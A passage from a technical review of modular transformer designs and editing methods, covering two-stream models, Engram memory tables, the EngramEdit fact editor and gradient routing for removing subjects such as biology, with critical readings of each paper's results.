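After the last layer, the model adds the two streams and turns the sum into logits. Attention has two inputs because it uses the sum of the streams at that layer to decide which positions to attend to, but copies content only from the token stream.

Meng and colleagues traced the recall of facts such as the Space Needle's location from a feed-forward layer at "Needle", through attention, to the answer. The Dual-Stream Transformer can't use this route because its attention can't copy what a feed-forward layer writes, though that output can change how much later positions attend to "Needle". The model would have to copy the tower's name forward first, then retrieve the city at the position where it answers.

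In the frozen-token variant, the token stream keeps the original embedding throughout, and both kinds of layer write to the context stream:

t(ℓ) = t(0)

c(ℓ+1) = c(ℓ) + Attn + FFN

Each head copies a weighted mix of the original embeddings, so its attention weights show which words the content came from. But the context stream holds the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers, much like an ordinary residual stream without the token's own embedding.

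### Channelized mixing and its cost

Kerce and Fox also divide each vector among the attention heads. With 8 heads and 512 dimensions, each head has a slice of 64 dimensions. Channelized mixing limits how these slices can influence each other.

| Option | What the matrix can do | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Pass every slice through unchanged | 0 |
| Independent | Transform each slice without using the others | 32,768 |
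| Kronecker | Add multiples of whole slices to each other | 64 |
| Dense | Mix all dimensions freely, as in an ordinary transformer | 262,144 |

For example, a Kronecker weight of 0.5 from head 3 to head 1 adds half of head 3's slice to head 1's, coordinate by coordinate. The matrix therefore reduces to an 8-by-8 table that a person can read. The limits on mixing apply to the content that attention copies and, optionally, to the feed-forward layers, but computing where to attend always mixes all the slices.

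| Attention | Feed-forward layers | Loss | Rise in loss | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | – | – |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% | 6% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% | 8% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 8% | 22% |

The full interpretability tax is larger than these figures, because the dense model in the first row already has two streams. In a separate comparison with a larger vocabulary, a single-stream model had a loss of 2.58, the standard two-stream model 2.67 and the frozen-token variant 2.66. Splitting the stream therefore raises loss by about another 3%, which is an 8% to 9% increase in perplexity.

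Kerce and Fox recommend Kronecker attention with dense feed-forward layers for most uses. In that configuration, an edit to one head's slice can affect every other head's slice at the next feed-forward layer.

### Deleting a stream

For the deletion test, Kerce and Fox used the recommended mixing and let attention update the token stream. They changed one stream of the trained model and measured the loss again. The last column gives perplexity as a multiple of the intact model's.

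| Change | Loss | Rise in loss | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 | – | 1 |
| Context stream set to zero | 3.12 | 9.5% | 1.3 |
| Token stream replaced with random token embeddings | 3.65 | 28% | 2.2 |
| Token stream set to zero | 3.89 | 36% | 2.8 |

Kerce and Fox take the difference between the streams as confirmation that they have separate functions, with the token stream carrying essential content and the context stream refining it. But total loss can't show this, because the average rise of 0.27 nats could come from losing one ability and keeping another, or from slight damage to everything. For example, a model without its context stream might fail to predict which city a landmark is in but still repeat a name from earlier in the text.

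Unequal damage would probably also appear in an ordinary transformer. A researcher could check by subtracting all the MLP outputs from the residual stream just before the logits, then comparing the damage with the damage from subtracting everything else. Kerce and Fox did not run this comparison, so their numbers may reflect what attention and MLPs contribute in any transformer.

What the losses mean also depends on where in the network the deletion happened, which the paper does not specify. If the token stream were zero from the first layer on, the model would receive no information about the text and could only guess from how common each token is. Guessing uniformly among 4,000 tokens, the smaller of the paper's two vocabularies, gives a loss of 8.3 nats, and knowing the token frequencies would probably not lower this to 3.89. The deletion therefore probably happened late, perhaps just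 before the logits. By then, the feed-forward layers could have copied much of the token information into the context stream, and the context stream could already have influenced the attention weights.

Such copying is possible because layers write to separate streams but mostly read the sum of the two. Suppose one coordinate is 2 in the token stream and −1 in the context stream. A feed-forward layer reads 1, as it would if both were 0.5. If an edit sets the context stream to zero, the layer reads 2, so its output changes. A concept can also be in both streams. The embedding of "she" brings gender into the token stream, and a feed-forward layer can write gender into the context stream, where it would survive an erasure from the token stream. Within each stream, features still share a limited number of dimensions.

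Kerce and Fox write that random embeddings do more harm than zeros, and conclude that the model relies on the learned structure of the token stream. But their table shows the opposite, with loss rising 28% (0.80 nats) for random embeddings and 36% (1.04 nats) for zeros. Random embeddings, like zeros, carry no information about the text, so the missing information can explain at most 0.80 nats of the rise with zeros. The rest, at least 0.24 nats, is spoofing, the harm done by the zeros themselves.

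All the models had under 30 million parameters and were trained on grade-school teaching materials. The intact model's loss was 2.85, but the paper elsewhere reports 2.48 and 2.67 for the same design, so the deletion test may have used a model trained differently.

### Removing heads from two-stream models

Two related papers measure particular behaviours. *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) uses prompts such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it", where "it" should refer to the key whichever object comes first. The researchers switched off the heads whose attention depended most on the order of the objects, then checked whether the model still attended more to the tool (the key) than to the container (the box). They measured the damage as Cohen's d, the change in the average preference divided by its standard deviation.

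| Model | Heads switched off | Preference before and after | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 3 | – | −0.298 |
| Frozen token stream, independent attention | 7 | 0.0058, 0.0008 | −0.158 |
| Frozen token stream, independent attention and feed-forward layers | 5 | 0.0201, 0.0068 | −0.672 |

The model with 0.158 has an advantage over the ordinary transformer, which has 0.298. The abstract instead compares 0.158 with the 0.672 of "entangled baselines", but the model with 0.672 also has two streams, and it separates its heads more strictly than the model with 0.158.

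Even that advantage is doubtful. The model with the smallest d lost 86% of its preference, compared with 66% for the model with the largest. But the model with the smallest d initially gave the tool only 0.6 percentage points more attention than the container, so it had little preference to lose. The score also measures attention rather than what the model writes, and the researchers switched off different numbers of heads in each model. They trained a fourth model, with a frozen token stream and dense mixing, that would best isolate the effect of the split, but they report no result for switching off its heads.

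In *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, Kerce (2026) tested whether two streams prevent self-repair. He trained two models with the same frozen-token design, one in the usual way and one with per-layer supervision, which also requires the model to predict the next token from every intermediate layer. He then removed two heads that track names and other entities.

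| Training | Change on capitalization | Change on pronoun gender |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | −0.7 points | −3.3 points |
| Per-layer supervision | −2.7 points | −0.2 points |

With the usual training, removing the heads that were supposed to handle capitalization hardly affected it and did more damage to pronouns, so two streams alone were not enough to make the edit selective. Per-layer supervision seems to have helped, but the tests had only 8 capitalization cases and 16 pronoun cases, and another table in the paper lists the capitalization effects as 2.1% and 11.4%. Kerce did not train an ordinary transformer with the same supervision, so the streams may not have contributed to the improvement.

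### Separating storage from prediction

In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) divide the work by purpose rather than by layer type. In an ordinary transformer, the vector at each position must both predict the next token and store information for later positions. Monea and colleagues suspected that these jobs compete.

Their model inserts an extra "predict" token after every input token. The input position stores information, and the extra position makes the prediction. Later tokens can attend to all earlier input positions but only to the 64 most recent prediction positions. Both kinds of position use the same weights, and each has a complete residual stream that mixes attention and MLP outputs.

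Monea and colleagues trained models of five sizes on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. They also trained a control model that takes the same extra step but uses the prediction position for both jobs. The table gives the loss for three of the sizes.

| Parameters | Ordinary transformer | Extra step, jobs combined | Extra step, jobs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.086 | 3.065 |
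| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.611 | 2.591 |
| 1.68 billion | 2.458 | 2.410 | 2.390 |

Unlike Backpacks and the Dual-Stream Transformer, this design predicts text better than an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters. At the largest size, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 63.2% to 66.3%. Training takes up to twice as much computation per token, but text generation is only 6% to 10% slower.

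Much of the gain comes from the extra computation step. At the largest size, the control model achieves 0.048 of the 0.068-nat improvement. Separating the jobs adds about 0.02 nats at every size, so only the gain from the extra step grows with model size. The benefit of separation is unlikely to be noise, because it also appeared when the researchers repeated a smaller experiment with three random seeds per model.

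The paper's only intervention on a trained model cuts off stored information more than 64 tokens old, whatever its content. This raised the loss 1.4 to 2.2 times as much in the separated model as in the control, which shows that the separated model relies more on older stored information. The paper doesn't test any edit to a specific concept, fact or behaviour.

The design could still be useful for editing, because a researcher could steer only the prediction positions, hoping to change what the model writes without changing what it has stored about the text. But with the 64-token window, later input positions can read the steered vectors and store their effects. If the window were zero, steering one prediction position would directly affect only the next token, though that token could have further effects once it became part of the text. Monea and colleagues report that the loss is lowest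 with a small window above zero but not very sensitive to its size, so setting the window to zero might increase the loss only slightly.

### An experiment on selectivity

A direct test of whether two streams make edits cleaner would apply the same edit to two-stream and ordinary models and compare the damage at equal on-target effect. Gender would be a suitable concept, because the methods and tests already exist:

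1. Train several ordinary and several two-stream transformers on the same text until they reach the same loss. Otherwise, a weaker model may seem to suffer less damage because it has less ability to lose.
2. Erase gender with LEACE from the token stream, the context stream or both. In the ordinary models, erase it from the whole residual stream and, separately, from the running sum of MLP outputs, which is the counterpart of the context stream.
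3. Vary the strength of each erasure and measure how far it reduces the preference for "she" after "nurse". Train new probes on both streams to check for leakage.
4. At each level of reduction, measure the KL divergence on unrelated text, the accuracy on questions about professions, and whether the model still uses "she" for a nurse whom the text has introduced with "her".
5. Repeat the test with a concept that should depend more on the other stream, such as the spelling of the current word, and with random directions that disturb unrelated text equally.

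If two-stream models consistently showed less damage than ordinary transformers for the same reduction in bias, that would show that separate streams make edits cleaner. If erasing gender from an ordinary transformer's MLP outputs worked just as well, the benefit would come from choosing which outputs to edit, and there would be no need to train a model with separate streams.

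## Removing and editing a separate memory table

Backpacks and two-stream models divide up the vectors that a network computes with. Engram, which DeepSeek introduced in January 2026, instead gives the network a large table of stored vectors to look up. A researcher can switch off this table or change a few of its entries without changing any weights in the main network.

### How the lookup works

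Much of any text consists of names and set phrases. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that a transformer can need six layers to work out that the tokens of "Diana, Princess of Wales" name one person. Engram replaces some of this work with a lookup at each token position:

1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters. Researchers call such sequences n-grams.
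2. It turns each sequence into row numbers with eight hash functions, which are fixed formulas that scatter sequences across the rows of a table. Each function has its own table, so the lookup returns 16 short vectors.
3. It joins these into one memory vector e.
4. It adds αVe to the residual stream, where the gate α is a number between 0 and 1:

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(Ke) / √d)

Here h is the residual-stream vector at that position, d is the number of entries in h, K and V are learned matrices, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gate can close when the stored vector doesn't fit the context. A small convolution also mixes in the results from a few earlier positions.

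The row numbers depend only on the text, so an editor can tell in advance which rows a prompt will use. A Backpack offers the same advantage, but no layer follows its weighted sum. In DeepSeek's main model, by contrast, the lookups are in layers 2 and 15 of 30, and later layers process the results, so nobody can calculate the effect of an edit without running the model. Unrelated sequences also share some rows, because there are far more possible sequences than rows. The eight hash functions limit the harm, since two sequences that share one row will usually differ in the other seven.

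In DeepSeek's tests, Engram's interpretability did not come with worse performance. Cheng and colleagues compared it with a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters and used 3.8 billion per token, but the Engram model had fewer experts and kept 5.7 billion of its parameters in its tables. Engram's loss on held-out text was 1.622, compared with 1.634 for the other model, and it scored 60.4% on MMLU, against 57.4%.

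### Switching off the whole table

To find out what the table contributes, Cheng and colleagues suppressed its output in a trained model and left everything else unchanged. The model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on tests of factual knowledge, with the largest loss on TriviaQA. On reading comprehension tests, where a passage supplies the answer, it kept 81% to 93%.

Cheng and colleagues caution that the network never ran without its table during training. They expect the ablation to add noise for this reason, especially on tasks that mix several abilities, so they focus on the two kinds of task with the largest and smallest losses. It is normal for the table to add nothing at a single position, where its gate is closed, but not throughout a text. Some of the lost performance may therefore come from later layers mishandling the table's zero output.

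The percentages also exaggerate the contrast a little. On a test with four options per question, guessing would score about 25%, so a model that falls from 78% to 63% has kept 81% of its score but only 72% of its advantage over guessing. TriviaQA requires the model to produce the answer itself, so guessing would score almost zero.

Even so, the gap is large, which suggests that training moved many facts into the table without leaving a copy elsewhere. A model can still learn such facts without a table. The mixture-of-experts model has none, and it answered 48.8% of the TriviaQA questions, close to the Engram model's 50.7%. How many facts move into the table also depends on the model. In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) trained four small Engram models, with 178 million to 1.22 billion parameters, and found the same pattern, but the difference between factual recall and reading comprehension was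 about ten times smaller.

### Deleting part of a memory

Reading comprehension tests don't measure whether a model can still combine facts from its own memory, because the text supplies the facts. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Niu, June 2026) tested this ability in small transformers trained on an invented world of 2,000 entities. The models learned single facts, such as a person's employer, and had to answer two-step questions, such as where that person's employer is based, about combinations missing from their training data.

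Niu's memory is not an n-gram table. It consists of 128 small expert networks, and a router selects two of them according to the current hidden state. The main network is a block of three layers that runs four times and consults the memory between runs. Niu deleted random parts of the experts in five trained models:

| Share of memory deleted | Single facts recalled | New two-step questions answered |
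|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 80.7% |
| 25% | 99.7% | 52.4% |
| 50% | 79.1% | 2.0% |
| 75% | 11.6% | 0.1% |

Deleting a quarter of the memory cost the model more than a third of its ability to combine facts, although a test of single facts would show almost no damage. Lost facts alone can't explain the drop in two-step accuracy. If each fact survives the 50% deletion with a probability of 0.791, both facts needed for a question survive about 63% of the time, so two-step accuracy should be about 50%, but it was 2%. One possible reason is that recall only requires the right answer to rank first, while the second step depends on the exact vector that the first step produces.

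When Niu zeroed the MLPs of the main network instead, two-step accuracy also fell to 0.1%. This ability is therefore fragile wherever the damage occurs, and the result does not show that reasoning happens inside the memory. The method of removal also matters, since zeroing the memory's output left 33% of single facts, while zeroing the experts' weights left 2%. Still, the experiment reveals a kind of damage that a test of single facts would miss after any partial deletion.

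### Writing a new fact into the table

Switching off a table removes everything in it. In *EngramEdit*, published in October 2026, Cai, Wei and colleagues instead change individual facts. They use LongCat-Flash-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model with 31.4 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters in n-gram tables. Its memory is simpler than DeepSeek's and has no gate. It looks up sequences of two, three and four tokens and averages the results with the token's own embedding before the first layer. Cai and colleagues also derive a version of their method for gated memories, such as those in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, but all their experiments use LongCat.

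Like ROME, the method first finds a vector that produces the new answer. Suppose again that the edit changes the Space Needle's location to Paris, and that "Space" and "Needle" are one token each.

1. The model writes four paraphrases of the prompt, varying mainly the words just before the subject. The lookup at "Needle" covers up to four tokens, so "the location of the Space Needle" and "where is the Space Needle" use different four-token entries.
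2. Gradient descent finds one change δ to the memory vector at "Needle" that makes "Paris" likely after all five wordings. As in ROME, a penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a".
3. EngramEdit divides δ among the entries that the wordings use, for all the facts in a batch together.

For the third step, let A be a table of zeros and ones with a row for each wording and a column for each entry, where 1 means that the wording uses the entry. Each row of B contains the change δ that the wording needs, and each row of U contains the change to one entry. EngramEdit minimises

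‖AU − B‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

and the solution is

U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹AᵀB

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the penalties λⱼ. The penalty is heavier for short sequences and for sequences that are frequent in Wikipedia, because more unrelated texts use them.

With the paper's settings, the penalties for sequences of two, three and four tokens are 0.41, 0.11 and 0.06 when the sequences are too rare for an extra frequency penalty. The table shows how the solution divides δ in the example, first for one wording and then for five wordings that differ only in their four-token entry.

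| Entry | Share of δ, one wording | Share of δ, five wordings |
|---|---|---|
| "Space Needle" | 8% | 16% |
| "the Space Needle" | 31% | 60% |
| The wording's own four-token entry | 57% | 22% |

A new wording that shares only the first two entries would receive about two-fifths of the intended change if the edit used one wording, and about three-quarters if it used five. Using paraphrases shifts the change toward the entries that different wordings share, which counteracts the penalties' shift toward rarer entries.

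### What the memory contributes and what the algorithm contributes

Cai and colleagues made 2,000 edits from CounterFact in successive batches of 100. Their main comparison was with MoEEdit, a 2026 editor for mixture-of-experts models. MoEEdit changes the experts' weights in one layer and, like AlphaEdit, restricts the changes to directions that the model does not use when processing a sample of ordinary text. It also limits how much an edit changes the choice of experts in later layers.

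After the edits, EngramEdit scored 97.0% on generalization and 85.2% on specificity, compared with 67.1% and 63.5% for MoEEdit. The unedited model's specificity was 86.8%. But EngramEdit used four paraphrases of each fact, and MoEEdit used none. Cai and colleagues also ran the memory editors and MoEEdit with the same paraphrases, and the last two columns of the table show those results. All values in the table are percentages.

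| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Generalization, with paraphrases | Specificity, with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning expert weights | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 | – | – |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 | 59.8 | 66.0 |
| Fine-tuning selected memory entries | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 | 90.7 | 85.0 |
| Fine-tuning the original tables | 93.9 | 40.7 | 66.6 | 63.2 | 63.6 |
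| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 75.0 | 85.6 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

The high specificity comes from the edit's location rather than the algorithm. Plain gradient descent on each subject's memory entries had 85.2% specificity, the same as EngramEdit, while plain gradient descent on expert weights had 43.8%. A version that limits each weight change kept specificity at 83.3%, but only 15.3% of its edits succeeded. All the methods edited the same model, so differences in general ability can't explain these results, although the methods used different learning rates.

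However, the successful edits leave LongCat's original tables unchanged. EngramEdit stores a separate correction for each exact sequence and adds it to whatever the original tables return. Fine-tuning selected entries works the same way, so two sequences that share a row in the original tables keep separate corrections. Fine-tuning the original tables directly reduced specificity to 66.6%, little better than MoEEdit's. That version also changed the entries for every token in the prompt, including common phrases unrelated to the subject, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from shared rows. Either way, a separate memory makes an edit selective only if the editor chooses entries that few other texts use.

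Most of the gain in generalization comes from the paraphrases, which raised generalization for plain fine-tuning of the selected entries from 59.1% to 90.7%. EngramEdit's algorithm adds about 6 points with paraphrases and 16 points without them. The most important part of the algorithm is solving for all wordings together. When Cai and colleagues solved for each wording separately, generalization fell from 97.0% to 72.8%, and efficacy on ZsRE fell from 97.3% to 57.4%.

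Removing the heavier penalties on widely reused entries lowered specificity on CounterFact by only half a point, to 84.7%. Changing which sequence lengths could be edited had a much larger effect. Allowing edits to single-token entries as well reduced specificity to 74.6%, while editing only four-token entries gave 87.4% specificity but lowered efficacy to 68.9%. Excluding single-token entries already avoids most of the harm that the penalties are meant to prevent.

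The stored corrections are easy to undo. Cai and colleagues switched off the corrections for one fact at a time, on average fewer than five per fact, and 5,228 of 5,850 successful prompts failed again. Switching off the same number of random corrections caused no failures, but that control is weak because a prompt rarely uses a randomly chosen correction.

### The damage that remains

Average specificity can stay close to the unedited model's even when the edits do a lot of damage in a few places. The model had answered 17,534 neighbouring questions correctly before the 2,000 edits, and it got 567 of them (3.2%) wrong afterwards. More than 92% of these new errors were on questions that used at least one edited entry, and most of those entries belonged to some other fact. Only 0.28% of the questions that used no edited entry went wrong, perhaps because of rounding.

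These figures imply that fewer than one question in eight used an edited entry, and roughly a quarter to a third of those questions went wrong. The overall error rate was low because most questions did not use an edited entry. More edits would cover more sequences, so more questions would use an edited entry. Edits can also interfere with each other. After 5,000 edits, only 8.7% of the facts shared an entry with another edited fact, but these facts accounted for 48 of the 49 failed edits.

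Memory editing does less well on ZsRE, whose unrelated questions are ordinary trivia. EngramEdit lowered specificity there from 41.6% to 38.3%, while MoEEdit raised it to 44.4%. To see why, Cai and colleagues counted how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. EngramEdit and plain fine-tuning of selected memory entries each made about 13% of the previously right answers wrong. MoEEdit made between 5% and 6% wrong, and it also corrected more wrong answers. The earlier comparison of teacher forcing and free answers suggests that some of those corrections may reflect the style of the dataset's answers, but style can't explain why MoEEdit also preserved more of the right answers.

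The two tests may disagree because CounterFact's neighbouring questions share the answer that the edit suppresses, so they are especially sensitive to an edit that spreads through shared weights. Neither test covers other facts about the same subject, such as the Space Needle's height, although recalling those facts also uses the edited entry for "Space Needle".

The model mostly kept its general abilities after 5,000 edits, retaining over 96% of its average score on six language tasks. Scores on five of the tasks stayed within 4 points of their original values, a difference that could be noise with only 100 examples per task. The score fell further on the sixth, MRPC, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. Cai and colleagues suggest that two sentences with the same meaning can use different n-grams, so an edit may change the representation of one and not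 the other. Plain fine-tuning of the selected entries caused a similar decline, which suggests that the cause is the n-gram memory rather than EngramEdit's algorithm.

### Facts about individual users

Li uses the same kind of memory for personal facts, such as the name of a user's cardiologist. Each fact occupies about 16 rows, which the system inserts before answering that user's request and removes afterwards. The usual alternative is to train a LoRA for each user, which changes how the network processes all text.

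In Li's largest model, training a LoRA on a user's facts raised the loss on unrelated text by 1.784 bits per byte on average, more than tripling it, while editing the memory rows raised it by 0.00005. But unrelated text rarely contains the sequences that lead to the edited rows, so this test is weak evidence of how the edits affect text that does. Li trained the LoRA for 1,500 steps per fact, and a gentler procedure would probably have done less damage.

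Facts stored in a separate memory table can still interfere with each other. When Li fitted 1,000 facts for one user together, the right answer ranked first for only about a third of them, compared with at least 98% when each fact had its own rows. Li attributes the difference to interference among rows that the model reads in the same passage.

The memory's main weakness is that it depends on exact wording. If Li stores a favourite spice under "My favorite spice is", the prompt "I love the spice" ends in different tokens, so it leads to different rows and doesn't retrieve the answer. Li therefore stores the fact under every phrasing a user is likely to choose. On 16 facts with four rewordings each, this gave the right answer 96.9% of the time, compared with at most 75% for systems that search a list of written facts. However, the 96.9% score covers only phrasings that Li had anticipated.

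EngramEdit is less sensitive to wording because it stores its change under the subject's name, and most paraphrases contain the name. About 98% of CounterFact's test paraphrases used at least one entry that EngramEdit had edited for the fact being tested. The other 2% accounted for half of all paraphrase failures. Users could cause the same failure by misspelling the name, translating it, or describing the Space Needle as the tower from Seattle's 1962 World's Fair.

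### Combining edited facts

An n-gram memory is also limited when a question depends on two facts. Li notes that a stored fact is enough to answer "who is my doctor" but not "where does my doctor work", unless the user's memory also contains the answer to the second question. Li therefore leaves the reasoning to a single LoRA that all users share.

EngramEdit's results on MQuAKE show that the model has difficulty using an edit when the question doesn't name the edited subject. One test case changes Fernando Santos's citizenship from Portugal to the United Kingdom, and the British head of state to Emmerson Mnangagwa, then asks who leads the country of which Santos is a citizen. The model can use the first edit because the question contains "Santos", but nothing in the text leads to the second because "United Kingdom" doesn't appear.

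EngramEdit got 9.5% of two-step cases right when the model had to answer immediately. This rose to 36.9% when the model wrote out its reasoning first, because writing "United Kingdom" makes the second edit available. The best competing method, fine-tuning the expert weights, reached 12.6%, and MoEEdit reached 0.6%. EngramEdit's accuracy fell to 20.1% for three steps and 15.1% for four. The scoring is lenient, because a case counts as correct if the model correctly answers any one of several versions of the question. Memory edits therefore support some ripple effects that edits to the experts do not, but most multi-step answers are still wrong.

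Niu's memory does not depend on the wording of the question, because the router reads the hidden state. In a second experiment, Niu changed the first of two linked facts and checked whether the model's answer to the two-step question changed to match. The test covered only questions the models had answered correctly before the edit, and only edits that had changed the single fact. The table gives the range over five training runs.

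| Main network | Without a memory | With a memory |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve layers, run once | 0–3% | 71–96% |
| Three layers, run four times | 4–30% | 78–92% |

Repeating layers helped much less than adding a memory. But Niu edited different parts of the two kinds of network, and searched less thoroughly for the best place to edit in the models without a memory. The facts were also artificial and the models small, so the result may not carry over to models trained on ordinary text.

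In Niu's memory, editing one fact can still change others in the same expert. Editing a single row changed about 0.1% of random unrelated facts, but between 5% and 50% of the other facts in the same expert, depending on how similar their hidden states were to the edited fact's. Changing all 320 rows of the expert made the edit no more successful and altered 78% to 92% of the expert's other facts. Because the memory selects rows by hidden state, an edit can affect a question that never names the subject, but an editor can't list the affected questions from their text alone, as they could with the n-gram table.

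## Training a subject into removable weights

A memory table stores facts under particular words, but a model's knowledge of a whole subject, such as biology, is usually spread across the main network. The most direct way to keep a subject out of a model is data filtering, or training without texts about it. But filters miss some texts, and a developer who wants one model with the subject and another without it has to train twice. Gradient routing keeps the texts but controls which weights learn from them. Deleting those weights after training should remove most of the model's knowledge of the subject.

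### Gradient routing

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which changing the weight affects the loss. The training program computes gradients backward, from the loss through the layers. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of them with a mask that depends on the training text. If a is a layer's output and m is a mask of zeros and ones, they replace a with

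m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where "stop" leaves the value unchanged but lets no gradient through. The sum is still a, so the model's predictions don't change. But where m is 0, the weights that produced that part of the output learn nothing from this text.

In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed there.

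One method removes a subject by adding extra neurons to a model, training the model from scratch with the target text routed to those neurons, and then deleting them. A short round of fine-tuning on other text repairs some of the damage. The method was tested on a 28-million-parameter model of children's stories, where the target was any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. When some of these stories had no label, the method removed more of the subject than filtering the training data did. But it also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

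In a larger test, the removal was selective only after further training. Cloud and colleagues took a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on virology texts and by 1.94 nats on general web text. They then fine-tuned the model briefly on general text and retrained it on two virology texts. Afterwards, the virology loss was 0.18 nats above its original value and the general loss was 0.03 nats above, or about 20% and 3% higher in perplexity.

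### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that needs no repair, called selective gradient masking or SGTM. In every layer, they reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 MLP neurons for the target subject. The treatment of each training text depends on its label:

| Training text | Removable weights while the model predicts | Weights the text can update |
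|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | On | Only the removable ones |
| Labelled as something else | Set to zero | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

The training step in the second row prepares the model for the deletion. If the removable weights were always on, the other weights could come to depend on their output, so deleting them would disrupt every subject. The same concern applied to DeepSeek's ablation of its memory table. An SGTM model has already trained on retained text with the removable weights at zero, and the deletion makes that setting permanent.

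SGTM also blocks gradients at a different point. It computes every gradient normally, then sets those of the protected weights to zero. The 2024 method blocks gradients at a layer's activations, which also cuts off the earlier layers and distorts what they learn. It leaves the second MLP matrix unprotected as well. This matrix is the W in v = Wk, in the notation used earlier for fact editing. Its gradient depends on k and on the gradient arriving at v, and masking the gradient at k changes neither.

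### Removing Spanish

Shilov and colleagues first tested SGTM on a 64-million-parameter model. They trained it on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and machine-translated Spanish, with Spanish as the target for removal. To imitate an imperfect classifier, they mixed some of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled texts and compared SGTM with a filter that missed the same share.

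A model can have a very high loss on Spanish just because the deletion made Spanish words extremely improbable, even if it still encodes a lot about how those words fit together. The researchers therefore fitted a correction to each token's logit before measuring the loss.

With 1% of the Spanish hidden, SGTM's loss on Spanish was higher than the filtered model's and almost as high as that of a model that had never seen Spanish. SGTM also removed more Spanish than filtering at every other rate of hidden text tested. Filtering alone is enough when the labels are perfect. SGTM's loss on English was slightly higher than the filtered model's, at about the level the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training. The original gradient routing method did worse than SGTM on both languages.

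### Absorption and leakage

SGTM tolerates missing labels because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on labelled Spanish first creates features for Spanish in the removable weights. Those features are also active on unlabelled Spanish stories and help to predict them. This leaves less error for training to correct, so the other weights learn less Spanish.

Absorption works only if the removable weights are active while the model trains on unlabelled text. DEMix, an earlier design, gives each kind of text its own MLP and runs only one at a time. In the forest experiment, an unlabelled forest story therefore trained only the MLP for ordinary stories, and deleting the forest MLP removed nothing unless every forest story was labelled.

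Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption by measuring the size of the gradients relative to the size of the weights. Without masking, Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the removable weights than English text did. In the other weights, the gradients were similar for both languages, only slightly larger for English. This doesn't fit well with how little Spanish those weights seem to have learned, and the researchers suspect that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

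They measured how much Spanish reached the other weights by comparing SGTM with ordinary training:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same Spanish loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens seen by the SGTM model

In one run, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from every text that the filter misses.

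Shilov and colleagues repeated this with models of 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters, and increased the training text along with the model size. Larger models consistently leaked less. In the largest, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. However, these models are all very small and cover only an eightfold range of sizes. The researchers also left out the logit correction in this experiment, so some of the measured loss on Spanish may be the superficial kind that the correction removes. In that case, the true leakage would be higher.

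### Removing biology

The second experiment used a 254-million-parameter model, 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, and labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. The target subject was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The labels contain natural errors. For example, an article about a disease may be labeled "medicine" but still explain a good deal of biology.

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps. To make the losses easier to interpret, the researchers calculated how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. In the table, a higher number means a worse loss, and a negative number means a better loss than the ordinary model's.

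| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Culture, geography, history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge. An ordinary model reaches SGTM's biology loss after 1% of its training and the weak filter's after 5%. SGTM also removed a little general knowledge, which the paper gives as 5% in one place and 6% in another. The filtered models improved on general subjects because more text on those subjects replaced the biology in their training.

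The damage was greater in fields close to biology. Some of this damage is unavoidable because medicine draws on biology, and even the weak filter, which kept every medical article, had a 7% penalty. SGTM's penalty was 38%, well above the weak filter's but well below the strict filter's 67%.

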